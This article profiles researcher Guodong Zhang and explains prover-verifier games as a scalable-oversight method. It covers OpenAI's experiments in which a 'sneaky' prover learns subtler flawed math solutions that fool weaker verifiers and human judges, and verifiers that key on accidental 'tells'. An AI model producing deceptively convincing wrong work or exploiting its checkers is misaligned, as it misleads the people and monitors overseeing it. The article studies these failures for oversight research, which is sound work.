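# Guodong Zhang: prover-verifier games, research on training neural networks, and work at xAI

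## Zhang's career and public statements

Guodong Zhang (张国栋) is a machine learning researcher and the chief executive of Epochal, a company that wants to teach AI systems to forecast events. He did his PhD at the University of Toronto under Roger Grosse, helped found Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2023 and left it in March 2026. His link to AI safety is the 2021 paper that introduced prover-verifier games, which he co-wrote as a student and on which he is second author after Cem Anil. In this form of training, a powerful, untrusted model has to convince a weaker, trusted one that its answer is right. Most of his other academic work is about training neural networks.

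A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules written by a programmer. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent, the standard method for reducing the loss, repeatedly calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the set of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step.

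This procedure does not guarantee that a network's answers are true, because it only lowers whatever the loss measures. If the loss depends on a human grader's approval, a wrong answer that persuades the grader counts as a good one. This risk grows as models produce proofs and programs too long or difficult for the grader to check. Prover-verifier games are one proposal for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge unaided.

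### From Hangzhou to Toronto

Zhang studied information engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. He ranked first in his major three years in a row and won the university's top scholarship, according to *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (2026), a profile by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. In 2017 he moved to Toronto for a master's degree and then a doctorate. He also interned at Microsoft Research Asia, Google Brain and DeepMind.

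The University of Toronto interviewed Zhang when he graduated in June 2023. Goldberg (2023), in *The future of AI is in good hands*, attributes his choice of Toronto to Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose group there did much to make neural networks work. In the university's *New PhD graduate Guodong Zhang hopes to lead the next generation*, Zhang said that deep learning had "captivated" him and that Toronto led the field. He pointed to AlexNet, the network from Hinton and his students that startled other researchers in 2012 with its results on ImageNet, a large test of image recognition. He also mentioned the chance to work with the Vector Institute, a nonprofit AI research center. Asked how he explains his research to outsiders, he described models and algorithms that train fast and generalize robustly, which means that they keep working on data outside the training set.

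Zhang's University of Toronto homepage lists several papers under the heading "Avocation", which suggests that he saw them as separate from his main work. *Deformable Convolutional Networks*, a 2017 computer vision paper with six co-authors, was one of 45 papers, out of 2,143, that the conference chose for a talk. Two more, written with Chaoqi Wang, Grosse and (for one of them) Sanja Fidler, deal with pruning, the removal of parts of a network that it can do without. Zhang also gave a guest lecture in a course on the training dynamics of neural networks in early 2021, and that fall he was an instructor for Toronto's introduction to machine learning.

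According to the University of Toronto's *The future of AI is in good hands*, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI had already adopted Zhang's research. 量子位 instead lists Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, attributing the list to Zhang's remarks in the interview, and says that the labs used the work to train their models. The claim is plausible, since Zhang worked on training algorithms and interned at two of those labs. But universities write these profiles to celebrate their graduates, 量子位 does not name a method or a model, and neither source shows how much any lab depended on his work.

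### His remarks on AI safety

In the same interview, which Goldberg published on June 2, 2023, Zhang said he wanted the public to embrace AI as "a catalyst for positive change." He also said it was becoming more critical to make sure AI systems align with human values and "remain under human control," and he called AI safety "one of the most important and impactful problems we face today."

These statements are broad enough that researchers with very different views could have made them. They show that Zhang regarded human control of AI as a problem that needs work, but they don't commit him to any estimate of how likely a loss of control is, or to any particular law. He expressed both optimism and worry, so quoting only one would be misleading.

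### xAI, 2023 to 2026

Forty days later, on July 12, 2023, Musk announced xAI. The company's stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe," and its website listed twelve men, including Musk. Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, found that most of them had worked at Google or DeepMind. Zhang and Jimmy Ba, an assistant professor who had studied under Hinton, came straight from the University of Toronto. Ba, the better known of the two, had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, which Metz and McBride describe as the most-cited paper in AI. They list a third founder, Yuhuai (Tony) Wu, as a former Googler, but he too had done his doctorate at Toronto, and he and Zhang had written the 2021 paper on prover-verifier games with two other co-authors.

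Musk signed a public call in March 2023 for a pause in training powerful models, and xAI took on Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. These decisions by Musk and the company are not evidence of what Zhang, a co-founder, thought about a pause.

Records of Zhang's work at xAI are patchy, especially at the start. *xAI org chart* (Beltran, November 2023) listed him as a member of the technical staff and founding team, and as a former research scientist at DeepMind. Metz and McBride had found a DeepMind internship on his CV, and 量子位 also mentions an internship, so Beltran's list is the only source for the more senior post.

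量子位 says Zhang had a leading part in pretraining Grok, xAI's family of AI models. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building such a model, in which it learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. 量子位 says that Manuel Kroiss, another founder, was also responsible for pretraining at xAI, and The Next Web (2026) described Kroiss as leading the pretraining team when he left. 量子位 does not say when either man did this work or on which versions of Grok. Zhang was probably one of several people who led it at different times.

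The Information reported that Musk promoted both Zhang and Wu in 2025, and described them as two of the most important figures at xAI in its chart of the company's executives, last updated on November 23, 2025. Zhang also worked with Kroiss on the coding models that xAI sold as Grok Code.

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and two co-founders left within days of each other. On February 11, Musk told staff that xAI would have four main areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). According to 量子位, Zhang moved to Imagine in this reorganization, while Kroiss took on coding models and machine learning infrastructure.

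If 量子位 has the date of the move right, Zhang ran Imagine for about a month, too briefly to be credited with building it. On Thursday, March 12, he announced that he had left xAI. The same day, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up." Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) identified Zhang as the co-founder who oversaw image generation and named Haotian Liu as someone who had worked closely with him.

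Musk gave that explanation for the upheaval, but it does not show why Zhang left. Other founders were also leaving, including Zihang Dai, who left the same week. Fortune (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that nine of the eleven founders other than Musk had left by mid-March. The last two, Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, had left by March 28, a month after SpaceX valued the company at $250 billion.

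### Epochal and Time Portal

On November 24, 2026, Zhang, Dai and Kroiss announced Epochal. Bloomberg reported, citing a single unnamed source, that Zhang has put in $100 million of his own money (Коммерсантъ, *Выходцы из xAI Илона Маска запустили ИИ-стартап для предсказания будущего*, 2026). Epochal has not named any other investor (Constantin, *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*, 2026), and it declined to comment on its funding. The staff includes people who used to work at xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

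In its launch statement, Epochal argued that forecasting better than humans will reshape almost every industry, because every decision is fundamentally a forecast (林, 2026, *前xAI創始成員成立新創 推「時光入口」助AI模擬歷史預測未來*). Zhang's own comments were mostly about how to run a company. He wrote that the founders are engineers, researchers and product builders who believe in vertical integration, meaning that they build everything from the raw data to the finished agent. He also wrote that a small team with a single aim can change the world. He called Epochal's first product, which took 90 days to build, a warm-up.

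That product, Time Portal, gives an AI agent the web as it stood at a chosen moment between 1996 and 2026, so that the agent has to forecast an event that has already happened. An AI agent is a model that plans its own steps and uses tools such as web search. It learns to forecast by practicing on questions with known outcomes, but questions about the future take weeks or years to resolve, and an agent with ordinary web access can look up the answers to questions about the past.

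量子位 describes three parts. The search tool returns only pages that existed at the chosen moment. The page reader opens the latest copy saved before that moment. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, returns the copy nearest in time, which may be slightly later. Time Portal rejects a copy that is even 72 seconds too late, and either returns an earlier one or reports that it has no such page. For a question about an election call or a lottery draw, 72 seconds can be enough to give away the answer. The third part is a sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent runs its programs. Epochal sets back the sandbox's clock, operating system and downloadable software packages, because otherwise an agent that ran a command for today's date would discover that it was looking at the past.

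Epochal describes the idea behind its approach as "time as the universal verifier." A math solution can be checked against the correct answer, a program against tests, and a forecast against the event itself. The verifier in a prover-verifier game is instead a trusted model that judges an answer when it receives it. Persuasion can't change whether an event happened, so Epochal's check is very hard to fool. But it comes late and grades only the forecast, so an agent that was right for a bad reason gets full marks. Neither Constantin nor 量子位 reports that Zhang has connected the company's idea to his earlier research.

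To test its replay, Epochal had agents use the live web to forecast 347 questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, two markets where people bet on future events, while the outcomes were still unknown. Weeks later, after the questions had resolved, it ran them again in three ways: through Time Portal set to the time of the original forecast, with the current web, and with no web. It then compared the error on each question with the error in the live run. The correlation was 0.98 through Time Portal. Agents with the current web made almost no errors because they could look up the results, so the correlation was 0.16. It was 0.49 with no web, where agents did worse than in the live run.

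A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, so a correlation of 0.98 means the agents in Time Portal did well and badly on nearly the same questions as before, as they should in a faithful replay. This is a good result, though it comes from the company's own test. It does not measure how good the forecasts were, because a poor forecaster that repeats all its mistakes scores as highly as an excellent one. Correlation also ignores uniform changes in size. If a leak of later information had cut every error in half, the correlation would still be 1, so the average error in each run matters as well.

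The test also leaves out the hardest case, a practice run set before the model's training ended. Epochal's live run took place before the outcomes existed, so the models behind those agents could not have learned them in training. In a practice run set in 2008, the web in the sandbox may stop at August, but the model was trained on text that covers the collapse of Lehman Brothers that September. The agent may be recalling events it appears to forecast. One could train a model only on text from before the chosen date, or use only events after its training ended, but the second choice gives up most of the thirty years that make the archive attractive. The 347 questions were also only weeks old when Epochal replayed them, so they show little about how complete the archive is for 1998.

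The source of the old pages is also unclear. The archive holds more than a trillion pages, and 量子位 reports that Epochal's crawler, the program that collects them, can fetch over 10 billion a day. Ninety days at that rate would yield about 900 billion pages, close to the advertised total, but a crawler running in 2026 can collect only what is online in 2026. Unless older copies survive on live sites, they must come from someone who saved them at the time. Constantin points out that Epochal has not said how it gathered the archive or whether it has licenses for the pages.

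## How prover-verifier games work

Prover-verifier games build on the interactive proof, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier can rely on its own calculations but not on anything the prover sends. Suppose the claim is that 8,633 is not a prime number. A verifier too weak to search for factors can still multiply, so the prover sends 89 and 97 and the verifier confirms that their product is 8,633. If the prover made the same claim about 8,629, which is prime, no message it sent would pass this check.

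*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts from two properties of a good verifier, completeness and soundness. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it to answer "yes" when "yes" is correct. It is sound if no prover can trick it into answering "yes" when the correct answer is "no", even a prover far more capable than any the verifier trained with.

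The multiplication check has both properties, but a person had to think of it. For many important questions, nobody knows how to write such a check. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of deciding whether a program meets a specification written in ordinary language. Anil, Zhang, Yuhuai Wu and Roger Grosse proposed making both players neural networks and finding the check by training them.

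### The two losses

Each round starts with an input x, such as an image, and a yes-or-no question about it. The correct answer y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no." The prover sees x and sends a message z. The verifier then uses z, and whatever it can see of x, to give a probability p that the answer is "yes." The losses, averaged over all inputs, are:

- verifier's loss = −log p(y | x, z)
- prover's loss = −log p(1 | x, z)

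Here p(y | x, z) is the probability the verifier assigns to the correct answer, and p(1 | x, z) is the probability it assigns to "yes." −log p is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. So the verifier does well when it assigns high probability to the correct answer, and the prover does well when the verifier assigns high probability to "yes," whether or not "yes" is correct.

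Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 90%. If "yes" is correct, both players have a loss of 0.11 (using natural logarithms, here and below). If "no" is correct, the prover's loss is still 0.11, but the verifier's is 2.30. The players' goals therefore match when the claim is true and conflict when it is false. The prover's loss does not itself reward honesty, so an honest proof helps the prover only if the verifier has learned to accept good proofs and reject bad ones.

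### Why the order of play matters

In every round the prover sends its message before the verifier answers. But either player could be the first to commit to a strategy, meaning a full set of network parameters, or both could commit at once. If both commit at once, the natural outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If one commits first, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses its strategy knowing that the follower will respond as well as it can.

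The players may also see the problem instance (the input and its labels) before, between or after these choices. That gives eight versions of the game. For each version, Anil and colleagues asked whether every sound and complete protocol is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is a sound and complete protocol.

| Order of events | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | Failure |
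|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both players at once, then instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| The four orders in which the instance comes before the verifier's choice | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The simplest failure is a trivial verifier. A verifier that receives the instance before choosing its strategy can always output "yes" or always output "no," whichever is correct for that instance, and so reach zero loss without learning to check proofs.

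Flood-the-zone happens when the prover commits first, because uninformative messages give it a lower average loss. Suppose half of the claims are true and the verifier can't identify them without help. If the prover commits to informative messages, the verifier learns to use them and gives the correct answer a probability of 99%. On true claims, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 99%, so the prover's loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. On false claims, "yes" gets only 1%, so the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.61. The average is 2.31. If the prover instead commits to sending the same message every time, the verifier can do no better than giving each answer a probability of 50%, and the prover's average loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

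A more accurate verifier makes this worse. At 99.9% accuracy, the prover's average loss rises to 3.45, and it is infinite in the extreme case that Anil and colleagues work out, where the verifier is certain. Half of the claims are true, so a verifier that responds as well as it can will give "yes" an average probability of one half. If its probabilities spread out around one half, the shape of the logarithm means that the prover loses more on the false claims than it gains on the true ones. The name refers to the media tactic of putting out so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

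The coordination problem arises when both players commit at the same time. Good protocols are equilibria of this game, but so is a complete failure to communicate. Neither player can start a protocol alone, because the prover gains nothing by sending informative messages if the verifier ignores them, and the verifier gains nothing by reading messages that contain no information.

Committing first lets the verifier avoid both problems. The prover then faces a fixed rule, which it can't make more lenient by sending vaguer messages. If the rule accepts only valid proofs, the prover has to send valid proofs to get a "yes." The verifier also doesn't have to wait for the prover to send useful messages, because the prover will adapt to the rule.

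The proof of this result assumes that the verifier can choose at least one sound and complete rule, which would make its loss zero. Any rule that accepts some false claims, or that rejects some true claims whatever the prover sends, leaves the loss above zero. A verifier using such a rule could lower its loss by switching to a sound and complete one, so it isn't at an equilibrium.

The logarithmic loss, taken literally, leaves a small gap in this argument. A perfectly sound verifier gives "yes" zero probability on every false claim, so the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it sends, and the prover has no strict reason to help with the true claims. Always keeping the verifier slightly unsure closes the gap, and Anil and colleagues do this when they analyze training.

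### From equilibrium to training

A game can have good equilibria that gradient descent never finds. Anil and colleagues studied this with a task they call the binary erasure channel, which is small enough to solve by hand. The prover receives a bit, 0 or 1, and its goal is to make the verifier answer 1. The verifier receives only a single token from the prover. The prover can send token 0 only when the bit is 0 and token 1 only when the bit is 1, so token 1 proves that the bit is 1. The other tokens are blanks, which the prover can send at any time.

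They proved that gradient descent reaches the good protocol when both players learn at once, provided that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and every permitted token has some chance of appearing at the start. If the prover begins by sending mostly blanks, a blank is about equally likely to mean 0 or 1, whereas token 1 always means 1, so the prover does better by sending token 1 when it can. Once it does so in half of the cases where the bit is 1, only a third of the blanks come from a 1, and once it does so in nine cases out of ten, only one blank in eleven does. The verifier becomes less and less likely to accept blanks, until the prover always sends token 1 when the bit is 1 and the verifier accepts nothing else.

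If the prover commits first, it accounts for how the verifier will respond to each change. Its gradients then point the other way, and it ends up sending only blanks, which is the flood-the-zone strategy again.

In their experiments, Anil and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, although only the verifier-first game has a full guarantee. Training the verifier as the leader requires calculating how the prover would respond to every small change in the verifier, which often takes too much computation. But every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could find a Nash equilibrium and then test whether it was good. They updated the two networks in turn, citing a result from Zhang's research on games.

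For the binary erasure channel, they trained two small networks with 16 tokens and updated the verifier five times for each prover update. The verifier learned the right rule after about 400 steps.

The other task, FindThePlus, is a visual search. Each image is a 10×10 grid of red and blue pixels that contains exactly one plus sign, three pixels wide and three high. The verifier has to say what color the plus is. One passage in the paper treats red as the "yes" answer, but the pictures show the prover arguing for blue. The prover sees the whole image and sends the verifier 32 numbers. The verifier converts them into positions for four magnified windows and answers using only what the windows show.

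After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier looked there and rejected it. This is how a sound protocol should work, because even the prover's best attempt at deception fails. The result depended partly on the verifier's design, which turned every message into places to look, so the networks did not have to learn that a location makes a good proof.

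### Testing the verifier

A verifier can reach high accuracy in training without checking proofs. It may instead have learned to recognize a "tell," an accidental feature of the messages that differs between true and false claims. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. A cooperative prover could show the verifier a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. The verifier would always be right, although neither patch is evidence of a boat or an island. A dishonest prover could then show it the sky from a picture of a boat and get the answer "island."

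Anil and colleagues therefore tested each verifier after freezing it, so it could no longer adapt. In one test, they trained the prover against it for another 500 steps. In the other, they skipped the prover and used a powerful optimization method to adjust the message itself, to make the verifier as confident of "yes" as possible. Both tests prevent the verifier from relying on the habits of the prover it trained with. For comparison, they ran the same tests on verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers, which always argued for the correct answer.

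All the verifiers still accepted every true claim. On false claims, those trained in the game scored between 0.99 and 1.0, and those trained with cooperative provers scored 0.0. The tables label this score precision, but their captions label it specificity. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and specificity is the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. A verifier that accepts every true claim gives some correct "yes" answers, so its precision can't be 0. The scores of 0.0 must therefore be specificity, so the cooperatively trained verifiers accepted every false claim.

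The difference arises because a verifier gains nothing in training from learning to check if its prover never argues for a false answer. The comparison shows that training against a dishonest prover matters, but not that the game works better than other ways of making a network hard to fool.

The scores are also best cases. On the binary erasure channel, Anil and colleagues kept training until the frozen verifier's scores were perfect. For FindThePlus, they reported the best of four runs, at the point in training where the verifier did best against optimized messages. They noted that its performance tended to fluctuate during training. So training can produce a robust verifier, but the results don't show how reliably it does. Anil and colleagues also acknowledged that there could be hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept.

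### Limits of the theory and the experiments

A programmer could solve both tasks in a few lines of code. Anil and colleagues said that future work should take on harder problems, and suggested some whose answers nobody yet knows how to verify. As late as 2025, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues wrote in *Neural Concept Verifier* that nobody had applied the games to complex, high-dimensional images. In their system, a separate model, trained in advance, converts each image into a list of concepts. A helpful prover and a misleading one each pick a few of these concepts, and the verifier classifies the image from those alone. This performed better than playing the game on pixels, but the game doesn't test the model that supplies the concepts, so the verifier can't detect when that model reports something that isn't in the image.

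The assumption that a sound and complete protocol exists is harder to avoid. Wäldchen and colleagues object that many classification problems, including those in their own experiments, have no perfectly sound and complete strategy when the prover can send only limited evidence. For example, a few pixels of a badly written digit may fit both a 4 and a 9.

Hammond and Adam-Day found that the theorem fails if the verifier is allowed some errors. They call a protocol valid if its highest chance of rejecting a true claim and its highest chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. Under this looser standard, a valid protocol may not be a verifier-first equilibrium, and an equilibrium may not be valid. The losses in the 2021 game are averages, so a verifier can improve its score by doing better on common inputs and worse on rare ones, but soundness must hold for every input. Hammond and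 Adam-Day make equilibria and valid protocols match again by scoring the players on their worst cases, which are much harder to measure and train on.

Even where the theorems apply, they cover only the equilibrium. Anil and colleagues warned that deploying a system before it reaches equilibrium could lead to unexpected behavior. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues proved a similar verifier-first theorem under looser assumptions, but they also have no formal guarantee that neural networks will find the equilibrium efficiently. A half-trained verifier paired with a persuasive prover could be less safe than no verifier if people trust the verifier's answers.

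The 2021 game also allows only one message, so the verifier can't ask questions. This restricts it to roughly the problems that computer scientists call NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Anil and colleagues point out that a message could get around this limit by containing the parameters of a network, which would then answer the verifier's questions.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested how much asking questions helps a verifier with graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure. A verifier that can ask questions can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover to find its counterpart in the other. Verifiers learned to classify the valid cases almost perfectly with several rounds of messages, but did not improve with only one message.

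### The contrast with debate

Debate, an older proposal for scalable oversight, instead helps the judge by having two AI systems argue against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which a human decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

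An opponent can make a huge claim checkable by narrowing the dispute. Irving and colleagues give one example in which two debaters count the primes in an enormous range. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and the opponent says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. A prover with one message and no opponent would have to prove the whole count at once. By narrowing disputes this way, debate can in theory settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger.

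The extra power can be hard to use in practice. In Hammond and Adam-Day's graph experiment, debate did no better than the one-message game. They attribute this to the task, which can be solved by a simple question-and-answer method that is harder to learn with more than one prover.

Anil and colleagues contrast their game with debate. Theirs has a single debater, the prover, and a different aim. In their reading, Irving and colleagues expected opposing debaters to make the system robust in itself, whereas Anil and colleagues wanted to use the game to discover proof protocols. With only one debater, the game depends more on the verifier. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out the flaw in a false argument, but the 2021 game has no opponent, so the verifier must have learned a check that will catch the false argument.

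They saw their aim as closer to later work on debate, which tried to determine what forms of human argument lead most reliably to the truth. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which an honest and a dishonest person argued about physics puzzles before a non-expert judge. When the debaters could write freely, the dishonest one often dodged questions and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument. The researchers then required each round to focus on one disputed claim, and let a debater question several copies of the opponent that could not consult each other. A liar now had to settle every detail in advance or risk giving contradictory answers. Barnes and colleagues found these rules by watching debates fail and fixing one problem at a time, whereas a prover-verifier game leaves that work to gradient descent.

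## What happened when the idea was applied to language models

Researchers other than Zhang and his three 2021 co-authors took the game from toy tasks to language models. In the first large test, at OpenAI in 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school math problems in a way that a much weaker model could check.

A language model usually solves a math problem by writing out its steps. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing keeps those steps readable. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a model this way. Its accuracy rose, but it started solving each question several times in a single solution, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made nearly twice as many errors as they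 did on solutions from a less heavily trained model. The decline was worst on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

The property that was lost is legibility, which OpenAI's researchers define as how easily a person or a weaker model can tell whether a written solution is right. They wanted to know whether training a model to convince a small verifier would keep its solutions legible to humans too.

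### One round of training

In the 2021 game, the prover always argued for "yes." In OpenAI's version, one large model plays two roles, depending on its instructions. The helpful role is to write a correct and convincing solution. The sneaky role is to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing the flaw out. The verifier reads the problem and the solution, then scores the solution.

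The researchers split the training problems in half, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones. Each round began with the verifier, a model with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of both from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. For a correct solution z₊ and an incorrect solution z₋ to the same problem x, its loss was essentially:

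−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋))

V is the verifier's score, and σ turns any number into a probability. The verifier's loss is 0.69 if it scores the two solutions equally and 0.13 if it scores the correct one 2 points higher.

The prover was trained next. It wrote a batch of solutions to each problem, and reinforcement learning made the solutions with high rewards more likely. Each reward was based on the verifier's score for the solution minus the batch average. Any solution that scored below average got −1, whether or not it was correct. A helpful solution that scored 1.5 points above average got 1.5 if its answer was correct and −1.5 if it was incorrect. These signs were reversed for a sneaky solution.

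At the start of the next round, both models went back to their original parameters. The only change was that the verifier's training data now included the sneaky solutions that had fooled the previous verifier, so the prover had to learn a different way to fool the new one.

The flat penalty of −1 makes being convincing more important than being right (or, in the sneaky role, wrong). Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of checking the math, the same problem as the "tell" in the pictures of boats and islands. To test how easily the roles could be told apart, they trained a very small model to guess which one had produced a solution. With the main reward, the model guessed almost perfectly by the end of the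 first round but did little better than chance in the last. With the alternative reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout.

The size of the verifier also mattered. Training went much the same way with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't do the checking, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, but they say badly tuned settings could also be the cause. If the lower limit is real, the method won't work for oversight when the prover is too far ahead of its verifier.

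### What the verifiers and the human judges caught

The researchers tested the verifiers by training new provers to play only the sneaky role, using three different rewards. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

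The verifiers did get harder to fool, but only by the kind of attacker tested. All three attacks learned from the verifier's scores, and none used its internal parameters. Soundness in the original sense requires a verifier to resist every sneaky prover. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to find out whether a verifier can do this, and they call their own tests "far from complete".

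In the main human test, 75 contractors judged solutions within the 45-second limit, without calculators or scratch paper. The researchers dropped four contractors whose results were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. As training went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the last round, the solutions were about as legible as those of the original model, and far more of them were correct.

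The training improved accuracy while preserving legibility, which is a good result, but it didn't make solutions easier to judge than they were before it began. Legibility rose from one round to the next and ended up where it had started, so the early rounds must have reduced it.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. The paper's abstract says that human accuracy on them fell over the rounds, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with only ten contractors, who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could also have caused the decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" for this reason.

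Other evidence also suggests that the errors became subtler. When GPT-4 graded small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average portion improved over the rounds while the worst one stayed bad, which suggests a single flaw in otherwise sound work. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and got 75 for the father. All the arithmetic in the round 3 solution is right, so a judge has to compare the solution with the question to find the mistake.

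The procedure depends on known answers. During training, a program marked a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning would have counted as correct, although the contractors had to judge the solution itself. The more serious difficulty is that people most need help with problems whose answers nobody knows. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers will stay legible on others, but they didn't test this, and they trained on a single dataset, which they describe as relatively easy.

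### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. According to OpenAI, it improved half as much. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model.

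Losing that much accuracy gives developers a strong reason to skip legibility training. But the loss may come from using the same text to find an answer and to explain it, since the steps that help a model find an answer need not be the ones that best show a reader why it is right. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable justification. They also suggested this for safety, because pressure on a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions.

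Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, built such a system. They trained a solver only to produce correct answers, then froze it. A translator rewrote the solver's work for a small verifier and had to keep the solver's answer, even if it was wrong. A sneaky translator was given the true answer so that it could avoid it, and wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers. Kim and Lee proved that in the verifier-first equilibrium of this game, the translator keeps every answer and the verifier is sound and complete.

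The solver and translator used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the verifier used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school math problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. This was almost guaranteed, though, because a translator that copies the final answer keeps the solver's accuracy even if its explanation is bad. There is little evidence on the more important question of whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, and the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They didn't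 test the translations on people.

Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game also did much worse than OpenAI's, achieving about 27% of the solver's gain compared with half. They point out that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of the lost accuracy. If so, a private scratchpad might recover much of it without a separate translator.

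### Verifiers written by people

All of these verifiers are neural networks, so each may have weaknesses that nobody has found. For some tasks, people can write a verifier instead and prove that it is sound. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained models to satisfy such verifiers. Shafi Goldwasser also co-wrote the 1985 paper that introduced interactive proofs.

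Their test task was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 92 and 78, it is 2. Co-author Paradise (2026) uses this example in the lecture *Self-Proving Models* to show how the proof works. The model sends its answer along with two more numbers, −11 and 13. The verifier checks that 2 divides both 92 and 78, and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any number that divides both 92 and 78 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 2. The verifier therefore rejects any wrong answer, however capable the prover is.

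A small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learned to give the right divisor 99.8% of the time without proofs. When the researchers trained it on examples of valid proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved its answer only 60.3% of the time. More than a third of its answers were correct but unproved, so a cautious user would have to discard them. Adding intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the classic method for finding the divisor, to the examples raised the share of proved answers to 96.7%, or 96.0% in Amit and colleagues' later version of the paper. The models also proved answers that needed more steps than the training examples showed, so they weren't just copying the steps.

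The later version also tested reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever the verifier accepted. This was slow, but it raised the proved share from 60.3% to 78.3% without further example proofs. Amit and colleagues present the now common practice of training language models on automatically checked rewards as an implementation of this idea. But the check in that practice often only compares a final answer with a stored one, and Paradise acknowledges that the verifiers "have rarely been provably sound."

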